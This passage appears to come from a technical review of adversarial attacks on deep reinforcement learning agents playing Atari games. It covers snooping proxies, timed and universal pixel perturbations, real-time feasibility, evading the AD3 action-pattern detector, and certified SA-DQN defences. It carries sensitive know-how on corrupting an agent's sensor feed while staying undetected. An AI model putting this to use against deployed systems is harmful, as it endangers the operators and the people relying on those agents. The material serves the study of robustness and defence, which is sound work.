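The small number of networks is a more serious concern. Each combination had at most three, and sometimes only one, so a single unusually fragile agent could shift the average. An accident is less likely because the same pattern appeared on three games, and Sun and colleagues' later results also support this pattern. They applied Huang and colleagues' attack to DQN and A2C agents and averaged the score over 1,000 games. The table gives the five games on which they attacked both types of agent.

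| Game | DQN budget | DQN score, clean → attacked | A2C budget | A2C score, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 → −10 | 0.0005 | 20 → −4 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 → 819 | 0.001 | 1,615 → 1,062 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 → 30 | 0.001 | 258 → 139 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 → 17,012 | 0.002 | 34,367 → 9,198 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 → 3,820 | 0.005 | 1,752 → 356 |

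On Pong, Alien and Tutankham, the DQN lost more than A2C even though its adversary had a smaller budget. On RoadRunner and Seaquest, A2C lost a somewhat larger share of its score, but its adversary's budget was four and ten times as large, respectively.

DQNs may not be more vulnerable than other agents to every kind of perturbation. When *Minimalistic Attacks* altered only a few pixels in Space Invaders, A2C started with a higher score than DQN but lost it faster. This doesn't directly contradict Huang and colleagues, since the gap they report was widest for L-infinity attacks, which spread the change over the whole frame.

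### Attacking without the victim's weights

All these results are for an adversary that can read the victim's network. Huang and colleagues also tested two black-box adversaries that could train their own agents in the same game. One knew the victim's algorithm, architecture and training settings, but not its random starting weights. The other did not know the algorithm or settings either. Each computed perturbations on its own agent and added them to the victim's observations. The experiment covered every available pairing of the top agents.

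The perturbations became less effective as the adversary knew less about the target agent. On most games, however, even perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm lowered the target's score significantly, particularly at larger perturbation budgets. This transfer was not guaranteed, because a reinforcement learner's experience depends on how it plays, so two agents could have come to rely on quite different features.

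For L1 attacks, perturbations computed for an agent trained with a different algorithm were nearly as effective as white-box ones in most cases. This may be because any agent that plays Pong well has to look for the ball, however it learned to play, and so can be misled by the false one. If this guess is right, the perturbations that transfer best are the ones that alter what the picture shows.

The second adversary still had a network with the same architecture as the target's, even when it didn't know the target's training algorithm, because the agents shared an architecture and preprocessing across all three algorithms. More importantly, it could play the game as much as it liked, which an intruder on a company's private system probably could not.

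### The snooping study

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed that access. Their adversary intercepts and alters the frames but cannot run the environment. Depending on the version, it may also eavesdrop on the victim's actions, its rewards, both or neither. Their example is a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which returns driving commands through a separate channel. An intruder might get into one channel but find the other encrypted.

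Since the adversary can't train an agent of its own, it trains a proxy, a network that learns a related task from what it overhears:

- With frames alone, a "psychic" learns to predict the next frame.
- With frames and rewards, an "assessor" learns to predict the discounted rewards still to come.
- With frames and actions, an "imitator" learns to predict the victim's next action.

The adversary then applies gradient methods to the proxy and passes the altered frames to the victim. None of the proxies estimates Q-values for several actions, and the psychic has no information about what actions exist. Inkawhich and colleagues still expected the attack to work, because a network that predicts where the paddle will move has to use many of the same features as the agent moving it.

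They tested this on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, against DQNs and agents trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method related to TRPO. They found that small uniform random noise was enough to harm ordinary agents significantly, which they attribute to Atari frames being so clean and unvarying that agents get no practice with noise. To be sure that later losses came from the crafted perturbations, they attacked only agents that had trained with random noise, a precaution Huang and colleagues did not take.

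On all four games, the imitator did about as much damage as a full surrogate, which is an agent trained in the victim's own environment. The assessor generally needed a larger budget to do the same damage. The psychic was usually weaker than the imitator and the surrogate, but roughly equalled them in Breakout. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout being predictable from one frame to the next, so the psychic only has to learn how the agent moves. In Pong, it also has to predict the opponent's paddle.

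An iterative attack was no better than a single gradient step. The researchers suspect that its perturbations fit the proxy too closely to transfer to the victim. With access to both actions and rewards, the adversary could also predict which frames were worth attacking, though less well than a surrogate could.

The snooping attack is harder than its name suggests. The proxies learn from batches of 100,000 recorded steps, so the adversary has to eavesdrop for a long time before it can attack, and the victim must not change in the meantime. The adversary must also be able to alter the frames, which is the hardest part of a man-in-the-middle attack and which the study assumes is possible. The perturbations can also be larger. Inkawhich and colleagues' example Pong frame has an L-infinity budget of 0.03, or nearly eight grey levels. A perturbation of that size would easily survive rounding,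 but a person might well notice it against Pong's plain background.

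## Attacking few frames, and fast enough to matter

Huang and colleagues altered every frame, and they could pause their simulated games to compute each perturbation. On a live feed, each altered frame increases an adversary's risk of being caught, so some researchers have tried to hide attacks by altering only a few frames. Live frames also arrive on schedule, so a perturbation that takes too long to compute is useless.

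### Choosing when to attack

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from the fact that a wrong move often costs nothing, for instance when the ball in Pong is far from the paddle. (They are not the Lin and colleagues who attacked StarCraft units.)

They write the adversary's problem as a choice of perturbations $\delta_t$ and switches $b_t$, each 0 or 1, that minimise the agent's expected return:

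$$\min_{b,\delta}\;R(\bar s_1,\dots,\bar s_L),\qquad \bar s_t=s_t+b_t\delta_t,\qquad \sum_t b_t\le\Gamma$$

The limit $\Gamma$ is the number of steps the adversary may attack. An episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ ways to set the switches, and each attack changes the states that follow, so Lin and colleagues don't try to solve this exactly. They use a rule of thumb instead, which is to attack when the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. For a DQN, they turn the Q-values into probabilities $p_a$ with the same softmax as Huang and colleagues, at a temperature of 1, and take the difference between the largest and the smallest:

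$$c(s)=\max_a p_a-\min_a p_a$$

The adversary attacks whenever $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, so a higher threshold means fewer attacks. For the invented Pong agent with estimates of 1.31, 1.28 and 0.90, $c$ is 0.13. If all rewards in the game were multiplied by 100, $c$ would be 0.95, although the situation would be no more urgent. Because $c$ depends on the scale of the rewards, the adversary has to tune $\beta$ for each game and agent.

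On the chosen steps, the adversary uses Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method to try to make the agent take its lowest-rated action. The optimiser stops once the largest change to any pixel is below 0.007, or just under two grey levels.

Lin and colleagues tested attacks on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command). On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. DQN was more vulnerable than A3C in most of the games, though not in Pong.

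Attacking only a quarter of all steps is a real reduction, but the attacks are still not very rare. An Atari agent typically makes 15 decisions a second, so the adversary would interfere with almost four every second. Lin and colleagues argue that fewer attacks are harder to detect, which is plausible, but they didn't test the attack against any detector.

They also tried an "enchanting attack", which lures the agent into a particular state. The adversary trains a model to predict future frames from a sequence of actions, then samples 2,000 sequences at a time to find one that ends near the target. It perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action in that sequence, then plans again from the new state. For targets less than 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly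 appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate.

An adversary who could do this reliably might need only one short burst of attacks per episode. But the targets were states the agent had reached by taking random actions, and an attack counted as a success if the agent ended up with an image similar to the target's. Lin and colleagues don't report how often an unattacked agent would have passed this test, so some of the successes may have been easy to achieve.

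### Attacking when the value is high

Kos and Song used a different signal, the A3C agent's estimate of the value of its current state. The adversary altered a Pong frame only when that estimate was above 1.4, which Kos and Song took to mean that the agent was close to scoring. They compared this with altering every tenth frame. Both attacks used FGSM with a budget of 0.001, and the adversary made about 120 injections per episode with the value rule and 125 without it. The value-guided attack was much more effective, so timing accounts for the difference.

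The evidence covers one game and one type of agent, which was not a DQN. A DQN's highest Q-value could serve as the same signal, but a high value doesn't mean that the next action matters. If the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will score whatever it does. Lin and colleagues' measure is in principle better at identifying when the action matters, because it compares actions. Neither paper tests both rules on the same agent.

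Kos and Song also tried altering every frame but computing a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reusing it for the next nine. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame, and it cut the computation by about 90%. The result also shows that a perturbation made for one frame can still work on the frames that follow.

### The time between two frames

Tekgul and colleagues calculate how long an adversary has to act on each frame. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. Their Pong DQN takes about 0.4 ms to respond, which leaves the adversary 16.3 ms.

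FGSM took 1.3 ms on their workstation, so it meets the deadline easily. In an earlier version of the paper, Tekgul and colleagues classed it as too slow because 1.3 ms is longer than the agent's response time. The later comparison with the frame rate makes more sense, since the agent can't respond to a frame before it arrives.

Methods that take many gradient steps have more trouble finishing in time. If each step takes about as long as FGSM, only 12 fit into 16.3 ms. Twenty steps of PGD would take 26 ms, and a hundred would take 130 ms, by which time seven more frames would have arrived. These figures are rough, and a faster computer would shorten the times. Lin and colleagues' attack solves an optimisation problem at each time step it targets, and they don't say how long that takes. Attacking only a quarter of the time steps doesn't allow longer for each perturbation, which still has to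 be ready before its own frame is due.

The measured times also leave out some of the steps in a real attack. The intermediary has to receive the frame, decode it, add the perturbation, encode the result and send it on. On a compressed video link, encoding could take longer than the gradient calculation, and the compression might erase a change of one or two grey levels.

### Frames the agent has already stored

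Tekgul and colleagues regard FGSM as fast enough to use against a DQN but still unrealistic, because it perturbs the whole stack of four frames, three of which the agent has already stored.

*Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) adds that an adversary who perturbs the whole stack at every step perturbs the same frame several times, because successive stacks overlap. Depending on the implementation, these changes can add up to more than the budget $\epsilon$.

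Because the agent stores frames, the count of 25% also understates how many frames an adversary would have to alter. Lin and colleagues' formula adds the perturbation to the agent's whole state, which is four frames. To deliver the same input by altering frames as they pass, the adversary would have to start three frames before the critical moment. If the attacked steps were evenly spaced, attacking one step in four would mean altering every frame. If they came in runs, as they probably do when a ball approaches the paddle, fewer extra frames would be needed. A run of ten steps, for example, would need 13 altered frames.

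Altering only the newest frame would avoid having to start early, but it generally requires a larger change. It would also affect the next three decisions, including any the adversary meant to leave alone.

### One perturbation for every frame

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that misleads a network on almost any input. The adversary computes it before the attack, then adds it to each incoming frame. The adversary doesn't have to calculate gradients during the live feed, nor does it need to change stored frames, because each one already had the pattern when the agent received it.

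Tekgul and colleagues adapted a method that Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had developed for image classifiers. The adversary has white-box access and prepares the pattern $r$ as follows:

1. It watches the victim play one episode, records the states and copies the victim's Q-network.
2. It keeps only the states where the softmax probabilities of the actions vary more than average. This is a version of Lin and colleagues' preference rule, which here selects the training examples and not the moments to attack.
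3. It goes through these states one by one. If adding $r$ doesn't yet change the agent's action in a state, it finds a small addition $\Delta r$ that does.
4. It cuts the combined pattern back to the budget $\epsilon$ and carries on until the pattern changes the action in 95% of the states or the iterations run out.

The addition in step 3 comes from DeepFool, a method that moves an input towards the nearest boundary between two outputs. If $a$ is the current action, $b$ the rival and $h_b$ the gradient of $Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)$, then

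$$\Delta r=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\|h_b\|_2^2}\,h_b$$

To first order, this step raises the rival action's value relative to the chosen action's by $h_b^\top\Delta r$, which equals the action gap. DeepFool repeats the step until the action changes.

One version, UAP-S, has a different pattern for each of the four places in the stack, while the other, UAP-O, uses the same pattern in all four. UAP-S suits the agent that Tekgul and colleagues describe, which builds a new stack every fourth frame, so each frame appears in only one place. In a DQN with overlapping stacks, a frame keeps its pattern as it moves from place to place, so the UAP-S patterns would no longer match the places they were made for, a problem that UAP-O avoids.

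They compared these attacks with OSFW, an earlier method that averages the gradients over the first states of an episode, applies FGSM to the average, and uses the resulting pattern for the rest of that episode. They also made a version, OSFW(U), that computes the pattern once from a recorded episode and reuses it in later ones. The table gives average scores over ten episodes for DQNs attacked at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels. The times are for Pong.

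| Attack | Time to prepare | Time during play | Pong score (21 without attack) | Freeway score (34 without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | 1.3 ms per state | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| OSFW | none | 5.3 s per episode | −20.0 | 2.0 |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 | 4.0 |

At this budget, a fixed pattern is nearly as harmful as a new perturbation for each state. FGSM does more harm than a fixed pattern at smaller budgets. UAP-S still cut the score by more than half in every game at budgets of 0.004 (about one grey level) and above, for DQNs and for two other kinds of agent. Tekgul and colleagues recommend UAP-O only at 0.006 and above. Random noise at the same range of budgets did not lower the scores much.

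Tekgul and colleagues consider UAP-S and UAP-O less visible than FGSM because they leave more pixels unchanged at the same $\epsilon$. They judged this from images of the perturbations and did not survey viewers. A program could also look for a fixed pattern. Much of a Pong frame is plain background of a known brightness, so the program could compare it with a clean copy and find the same discrepancy in every frame.

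Tekgul and colleagues added the patterns to frames that the agent's software had already shrunk and converted to greyscale. An intermediary altering the raw feed on a real link would also need a pattern that still worked after those steps, and they did not test one.

### What a constant mask costs

Hussenot and colleagues measured more directly how much less effective an attack is when the adversary prepares its perturbation in advance. They attacked DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, in Space Invaders, Pong, Air Raid and HERO. At each step, their adversary alters only the newest observation, either by computing a new perturbation for it or by adding the same precomputed mask every time.

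They state their budgets on the 0 to 255 scale, so an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon=1$ is one grey level. They scale the L2 budget to match in the same way as Huang and colleagues.

With a new perturbation for each observation, a budget of 0.2 was generally enough to reduce DQN and Rainbow to the level of an agent acting at random. A constant mask with an L2 budget of 1 did the same to Rainbow in Space Invaders. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin report in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, a shorter account of the work, that DQN needed about 2. A perturbation prepared in advance therefore had to be about ten times as large for DQN in this game.

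Constant L-infinity masks did not work in Space Invaders, even at budgets of two or three grey levels. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where OSFW(U) used almost the same method, taking the sign of an averaged gradient, and ruined the performance of two DQNs at about two and a half grey levels. The games differ, and OSFW(U) has a separate pattern for each frame in the stack, while Hussenot and colleagues use the same mask for every frame. Neither difference clearly explains the result, so a universal perturbation's success in one game is weak evidence that it will work in another.

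Hussenot and colleagues also took control of a DQN by preparing one mask for each action. At each step, the adversary ran a trained Rainbow agent on the current state and added the mask for the action Rainbow would take. The DQN took that action more than 95% of the time, and its score rose to about Rainbow's level. Behzadan and Munir's Pong study lacked this kind of check, although the adversary here attacked an already trained agent rather than teaching it a policy.

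These masks are perceptible, and one of them changes a pixel by 75 grey levels. Hussenot and colleagues don't claim that the masks are imperceptible. They argue that a person could play just as well with the mask in place, since it is close to zero almost everywhere, but they did not test this on players.

### Attacking by query, and attacking a robot

The attacks described so far need the victim's weights, or at least a good copy of its network. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) consider an adversary who can only submit inputs to the agent and read its outputs, for example because the company sells copies of it. This adversary can estimate the gradient by finite differences, raising and lowering one pixel at a time and measuring how the output changes. The method takes two queries per pixel, or 56,448 for a stack of four 84 by 84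 frames. Pan and colleagues consider it too slow for real-time use.

They reduce the number of queries by starting from a random sample of pixels and then checking the neighbours of those with steep gradients. This relies on steep gradients lying close together. They describe the method as faster but still slow, and reach real time only by estimating gradients on a few selected frames and applying the resulting perturbation to later ones. This relies on similarity between frames, as does Kos and Song's reuse of old perturbations.

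These studies use "real time" in different senses. Pan and colleagues classify the white-box version of their sequential attack as real-time. Tekgul and colleagues, who call this method OSFW, needed 5.3 seconds, or more than 300 frames, to compute its pattern during a Pong game. Applying the pattern afterwards takes little computation, but the adversary must either freeze the game for those five seconds or leave the agent alone while computing it.

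Pan and colleagues also used a printed patch to attack a toy robot that navigates by sight, and believe they were the first to apply adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning to a physical robot. The patch had to work from different angles and despite printing errors, which are not problems for simulated attacks. But because the patch is an object in the robot's surroundings, the experiment provides little evidence about whether an attacker could intercept and alter the camera's feed in time.

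The DQN attacks by Lin, Tekgul, Hussenot and their colleagues were all run in simulation, without intercepting a physical camera or sensor link. The in-vehicle tool that replaces a car camera's frames shows that such interception is possible. To demonstrate the attack on a DQN, researchers would also have to compute and deliver a small perturbation between two frames, and show that it survives the camera's encoding and the agent's preprocessing.

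### Watching the actions for signs of an attack

Tekgul and colleagues designed a detector, AD3, that monitors the agent's actions instead of the pixels. When an agent is not under attack, the probability of each action given the previous one is similar from game to game. AD3 estimates these probabilities from 12 clean games and uses another 24 to measure how much they normally vary. During play, it compares the current game with the learned pattern and raises an alarm if the difference is too large over a certain number of steps.

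AD3 detected all five attacks on the Pong DQN without a mistake. In Freeway, it missed 20% of the games attacked with FGSM. It did much worse in Breakout, because attacked games can end within 112 steps and AD3 needs time to gather enough actions. Tekgul and colleagues report that for four of the attacks on the Breakout DQN, 30% of its alarms were false. With OSFW(U), it caught only 20% of attacked games, and 80% of its alarms were false. The paper's claim that AD3 detects all known perturbations is therefore too strong.

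AD3 assumes that the adversary attacks throughout the episode. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by attacking less often, but argue that this would also make the attack less effective. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of effectiveness can be small if the adversary chooses carefully when to attack. Running AD3 against a timed attack would test this, but none of the five attacks in the study was timed.

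### Whether rarity can make up for size

An adversary might hope to trade one kind of concealment for the other by making larger changes to fewer frames or smaller changes to more. Hussenot and colleagues propose something like this as future work, with a norm budget for the whole episode that the adversary could save and use when needed.

An adversary can trade perturbation size for number of frames only to a limited extent, because a DQN's action does not change in proportion to the perturbation. A perturbation too small to close the action gap leaves the action unchanged, so halving the size and attacking twice as many frames may have no effect. Timed attacks have a related problem, because they pick the moments when the agent most prefers one action, and the gap is often widest then. Unless the gradients are also steeper at those moments, the adversary needs a larger perturbation on the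 frames it has chosen.

Rarity also protects the adversary only if each altered frame is already hard to catch. Suppose a detector catches any given altered frame with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ altered frames unnoticed is then

$$(1-q)^n$$

Kos and Song's 125 injections, one every ten frames, imply episodes of about 1,250 frames. With $q$ at 1%, an adversary who altered every frame would almost certainly be caught, while one who altered 120 would escape about 30% of the time. If larger perturbations raised $q$ to 10%, altering only 120 frames would be no safer than altering all 1,250 at 1%. Real detectors don't treat frames independently, but altering few frames should still add to the protection that small perturbations provide, and should still be a poor substitute for keeping them small.

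How the frequency of attacks trades off against the size of the perturbations is unknown. Lin and colleagues varied how often they attacked but kept the same limit on size, while Tekgul and colleagues varied the size but attacked every frame. Mapping the trade-off would require varying both against the same agent, with a detector running.

The number of attacked frames also leaves out other ways the adversary could be detected. An intermittent perturbation may flicker, which a viewer could notice more easily than a constant pattern of the same size. The adversary must also intercept and evaluate every frame to decide which ones to alter, so it is always present on the link, even if it rarely attacks. And Lin and colleagues' attack on 25% of frames lowers the reward as much as attacking every frame does, so anyone monitoring the score would see the same drop.

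## Training a Q-network to keep its action when pixels change by one grey level

A defender who can't detect a perturbation can try to make it harmless. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN to keep its preferred action when every pixel may change by up to one grey level. Attacks within that limit made the ordinary DQNs in their tests lose almost all their performance. They called their method SA-DQN, after the state-adversarial Markov decision process, their model of an agent whose observations an adversary can alter.

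### The adversary's own learning problem

In this model, the adversary is a function $\nu$ that replaces each true state $s$ with one observation from the permitted set $B(s)$. In the Atari experiments, $B(s)$ contains every input in which each pixel is within 1/255 of its true value.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary $\nu$ depends only on the current state and never changes. This holds for FGSM or PGD attacks on a trained agent, but not for an adversary with a fixed number of attacks per episode, because it has to keep track of how many it has used.

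If the victim is a finished DQN, the adversary's choice of picture matters only through the action it induces. Write $A_\epsilon(s)$ for the set of actions that some picture in $B(s)$ would induce. Zhang and colleagues' equation for the victim's value under the strongest adversary then reduces to

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{a\in A_\epsilon(s)}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big]$$

This is nearly the recursion for Q-values, except that the adversary picks the worst available action. Finding the best attack on a fixed victim is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Its states are those of the game, its actions are the pictures the adversary can show, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. So a strongest adversary exists, and it gains nothing by acting at random.

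FGSM doesn't solve this problem because it perturbs each frame separately, with the sole aim of changing the agent's current action. Pattanaik and colleagues account for later rewards by aiming for the action with the lowest Q-value. But a Q-value is the return expected if the agent plays well from the next step on, and an agent under continuous attack won't.

Suppose a delivery robot is driving along a path beside a canal. Its Q-values are 10 for going straight, 9.5 for moving to the water's edge, and 8 for a detour away from the water. The edge has a high Q-value because a robot that steers well from there loses almost nothing. An adversary that picks the action with the lowest Q-value sends the robot on the detour, which lowers its expected return by 2. An adversary that plans ahead would send it to the edge, where one more wrong move would put it in the canal, even though by the robot's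 own estimates that is the less harmful mistake.

### A penalty on the worst-case action gap

SA-DQN doesn't try to model such an adversary. Instead, it tries to leave the adversary with nothing to choose from, by shrinking $A_\epsilon(s)$ to the one action the agent would have taken anyway. Let $a^*(s)$ be that action. The training procedure adds the following penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*(s)}\big[Q(\hat s,a;\theta)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s);\theta)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

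The expression in square brackets is another action's Q-value minus the original action's when the agent receives $\hat s$. The two inner maxima select the action and the permitted picture that make this difference largest, so the result is the worst-case action gap with its sign reversed. The penalty falls as this gap grows, until the original action leads by at least $c$, a small positive constant, in every permitted picture. Widening the gap further does not reduce the penalty.

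The invented Pong agent values up at 1.31 and down at 1.28. Suppose the worst perturbation within one grey level changes these estimates to 1.29 and 1.33. Down now leads by 0.04, and the penalty pushes the weights to reverse that, either by making the Q-values less sensitive to the pixels or by widening the gap itself. If $c$ is 0.1, training has to widen the gap to some extent, because the clean frame also belongs to $B(s)$ and the gap there is only 0.03. But if 0.03 is the true difference, a wider gap makes the value estimates less accurate. The ordinary loss pushes against this, and a multiplier on the penalty, between 0.005 and 0.02 in these experiments, sets the penalty's weight relative to that loss. This is one way robustness could lower the agent's ordinary score.

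In this scheme, the victim acts on the true frames and stores them in its replay memory. The perturbed frames appear only in the penalty. Behzadan and Munir's agents, by contrast, had to learn from a memory full of altered observations.

The penalty trains the agent to keep its highest-valued action, whether or not that action is good. A network that has learned nothing could avoid the penalty by always preferring the same move. Zhang and colleagues apply it only after the first 1.5 million of 6 million training steps, then raise the allowed pixel change from zero to 1/255 over the next 4 million and hold it there for the rest. The delay presumably gives the agent time to learn good actions first.

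### Searching for the worst frame, or bounding it

The penalty requires finding the worst picture in $B(s)$, which contains too many pictures to check them all. Even if each pixel could only rise one level, fall one level or stay the same, a frame with $n$ pixels would have $3^n$ versions.

Zhang and colleagues try two solvers. The first runs PGD on each training frame and computes the penalty from the altered frame it finds. PGD may not find the worst alteration, so the penalty can be too low and the network can keep a weakness that the search missed.

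The second solver, convex relaxation, calculates an upper bound on the rival's lead instead of searching for an example. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each unit's output, one layer at a time, using the ranges from the previous layer. For example, if a unit in the first layer has weights of 0.5 and −0.2 on two pixels, and each pixel can change by up to 0.004, the unit's output can change by at most $0.7\times0.004=0.0028$ in either direction. The ranges for the last layer contain the Q-values for every permitted picture.

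However, these ranges are too wide. If two units both copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and allows the difference to vary by 0.008 either way. Errors like this build up over the layers. Zhang and colleagues found the simplest version too loose to train with reliably and combined it with a tighter bound calculated backwards from the output. Training took about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 40 for the search-based solver and 15 for an ordinary DQN.

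A ceiling can also certify an action. If it proves that no other action can overtake $a^*(s)$ anywhere in $B(s)$, then no attack within the budget can change the agent's choice, including attacks not yet invented. The action certification rate is the share of actions during play that are certified this way.

### The four games

The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes without an attack and under ten-step PGD at 1/255, with the certification rate in brackets. The ordinary agent's RoadRunner figures come from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), in which Li, Zhang and colleagues retested the agent that Zhang and colleagues had released.

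| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN, PGD solver | SA-DQN, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 → −21.0 (0%) | 21.0 → 21.0 (0%) | 21.0 → 21.0 (100%) |
| Freeway | 34.0 → 0.0 (0%) | 33.9 → 23.7 (0%) | 30.0 → 30.0 (100%) |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 (0%) | 1,245 → 1,006 (0%) | 1,235 → 1,232 (98.4%) |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 → 0 (0%) | 34,032 → 20,402 (0%) | 44,638 → 44,732 (47.5%) |

This is a large improvement. With convex relaxation, the attack made no appreciable difference in any game, and PGD did no better with 50 steps than with ten. The clearest drawback is in Freeway, where, without an attack, the agent that PGD couldn't affect scored 30 and an ordinary DQN scored 34.

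The earlier *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids the tension between accurate values and wide gaps by using two networks. In its method, RS-DQN, a Q-network estimates the values, and a second network learns to imitate the Q-network's choices, using the chosen actions as labels and a certified defence from image classification. The second network can score one action far above the others even where the Q-values are nearly equal. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, RS-DQN scored 32.5 in Freeway under attack, more than SA-DQN, but the attack on RS-DQN used only four steps. Without any attack, it scored only 239 in BankHeist and 12,107 in RoadRunner.

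A certification rate of 0% is harder to interpret than one of 100%. The Pong agent trained with the PGD solver has a rate of 0%, yet it lost no points under the PGD attack. Either the agent has weaknesses that PGD misses, or the bounds are too loose to prove the robustness it has. The uncertified half of RoadRunner is ambiguous in the same way. Li and colleagues report 81.9% for the released SA-DQN agent in that game, against the original 47.5%, so the rate seems to depend quite heavily on the particular agent or on how one computes the bounds.

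The PGD attack is also milder than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues set the size of each of its $K$ steps to $\epsilon/K$. This guarantees that the total stays within the budget, but a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if every step pushes it the same way, whether the attack uses ten steps or 50. An attack with longer steps could explore more of $B(s)$.

These agents took in one frame at a time instead of a stack of four, so a man in the middle who alters the newest frame alters the agent's whole input. The objection about frames already in memory therefore doesn't apply. A change of a whole grey level also survives rounding, which would make this attack easier to deliver than Huang and colleagues'. However, Zhang and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, measured the budget on the network's input, not on a video link.

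### A certified action is not a certified reward

When every action in an episode has a certificate, the attacked agent takes the same actions as it would without the attack, so it gets the same reward. SA-DQN achieved this in its Pong and Freeway tests. The guarantee covers only the starting conditions tested, because a different start leads to frames that nobody has checked.

The guarantee on the reward soon fails if fewer than 100% of the agent's actions are certified. In BankHeist, 98.4% were certified, but that rate was measured along the path the agent actually took. If the adversary changes one of the remaining 1.6% of actions, the agent enters states outside that path, where the measured rate no longer applies.

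Finding the worst possible reward would require following every action the adversary might induce at every uncertified step. With $n$ such steps and $m$ possible actions at each, there are $m^n$ trajectories. (Zhang and colleagues mistakenly print $n^m$.) At RoadRunner's original certification rate of 47.5%, 525 actions in a 1,000-step episode would lack certificates. If the adversary had just two options at each of those steps, there would be about $10^{158}$ trajectories.

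A certificate also doesn't show that the action was good. An agent that ignored the screen would have a perfect certification rate, so the rate is informative only alongside the agent's score without an attack.

### An adversary that learns where to push

PGD, like FGSM, treats each frame separately, so testing SA-DQN against it does not show what an adversary that plans ahead could do. The best attack is the solution to a reinforcement learning problem, so one could train a second agent to attack the first. An attack called SA-RL does this directly, with an agent whose every action is a complete altered observation. This works when an observation is a short list of numbers, but with images the attacking agent has to learn to choose thousands of pixel values at every step.

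Sun and colleagues divide the job in two in their attack, PA-AD (short for policy adversarial actor director). A step against a DQN goes like this:

1. The director, a learning agent, looks at the true state and names the action it would like the victim to take.
2. The actor, which learns nothing, searches within the budget for the picture in which that action leads all the others by the most.
3. The victim sees the picture and acts.
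4. The director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed and learns from it.

The director has at most 18 options in an Atari game, because the console allows no more than 18 actions. It learns which of the victim's mistakes help the attack in the long run, so it could discover the canal in the earlier example. The actor computes the pixel changes by gradient methods, using the victim's weights.

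Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, paired with an actor that always finds the best picture, is the strongest adversary within the budget. The attack they run only approximates this adversary, because the director is trained for a limited time and the actor's search can fail. Its results are therefore a lower bound on the possible damage.

The table gives average scores for ordinary DQNs under attacks with budgets well below one grey level. "Best action" is Huang and colleagues' attack, which makes the agent's preferred action less likely, and "worst action" is Pattanaik and colleagues' attack.

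| Game | Budget | No attack | Best action | Worst action | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 202 | 0 |
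| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |

SA-RL barely lowered the scores of most of these agents, although it had as many training steps as PA-AD. Attacks that aimed for the worst action did less damage than attacks that discouraged the best one in every game except RoadRunner, probably because the worst action is the hardest to induce with such small pixel changes. The benefit of planning depends on the game. PA-AD did far more damage than the other attacks in Boxing and Alien, but in Seaquest a version of the best-action attack with momentum brought the score down to 2,337, almost as low as PA-AD's 2,304.

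Any perturbation within 0.0002 is also within 1/255 and 3/255, so the strongest adversary at those larger budgets can do at least as much harm to these agents. PA-AD had already reduced the score to its minimum in Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham.

The robustly trained SA-DQN agent had a certificate for every action in its Pong test at 1/255, so PA-AD could not have changed any of those actions, however well its director had learned. The certificates do not cover perturbations of 3/255 or some of the frames in RoadRunner, and a planning adversary would have the most opportunity to change actions in those cases.

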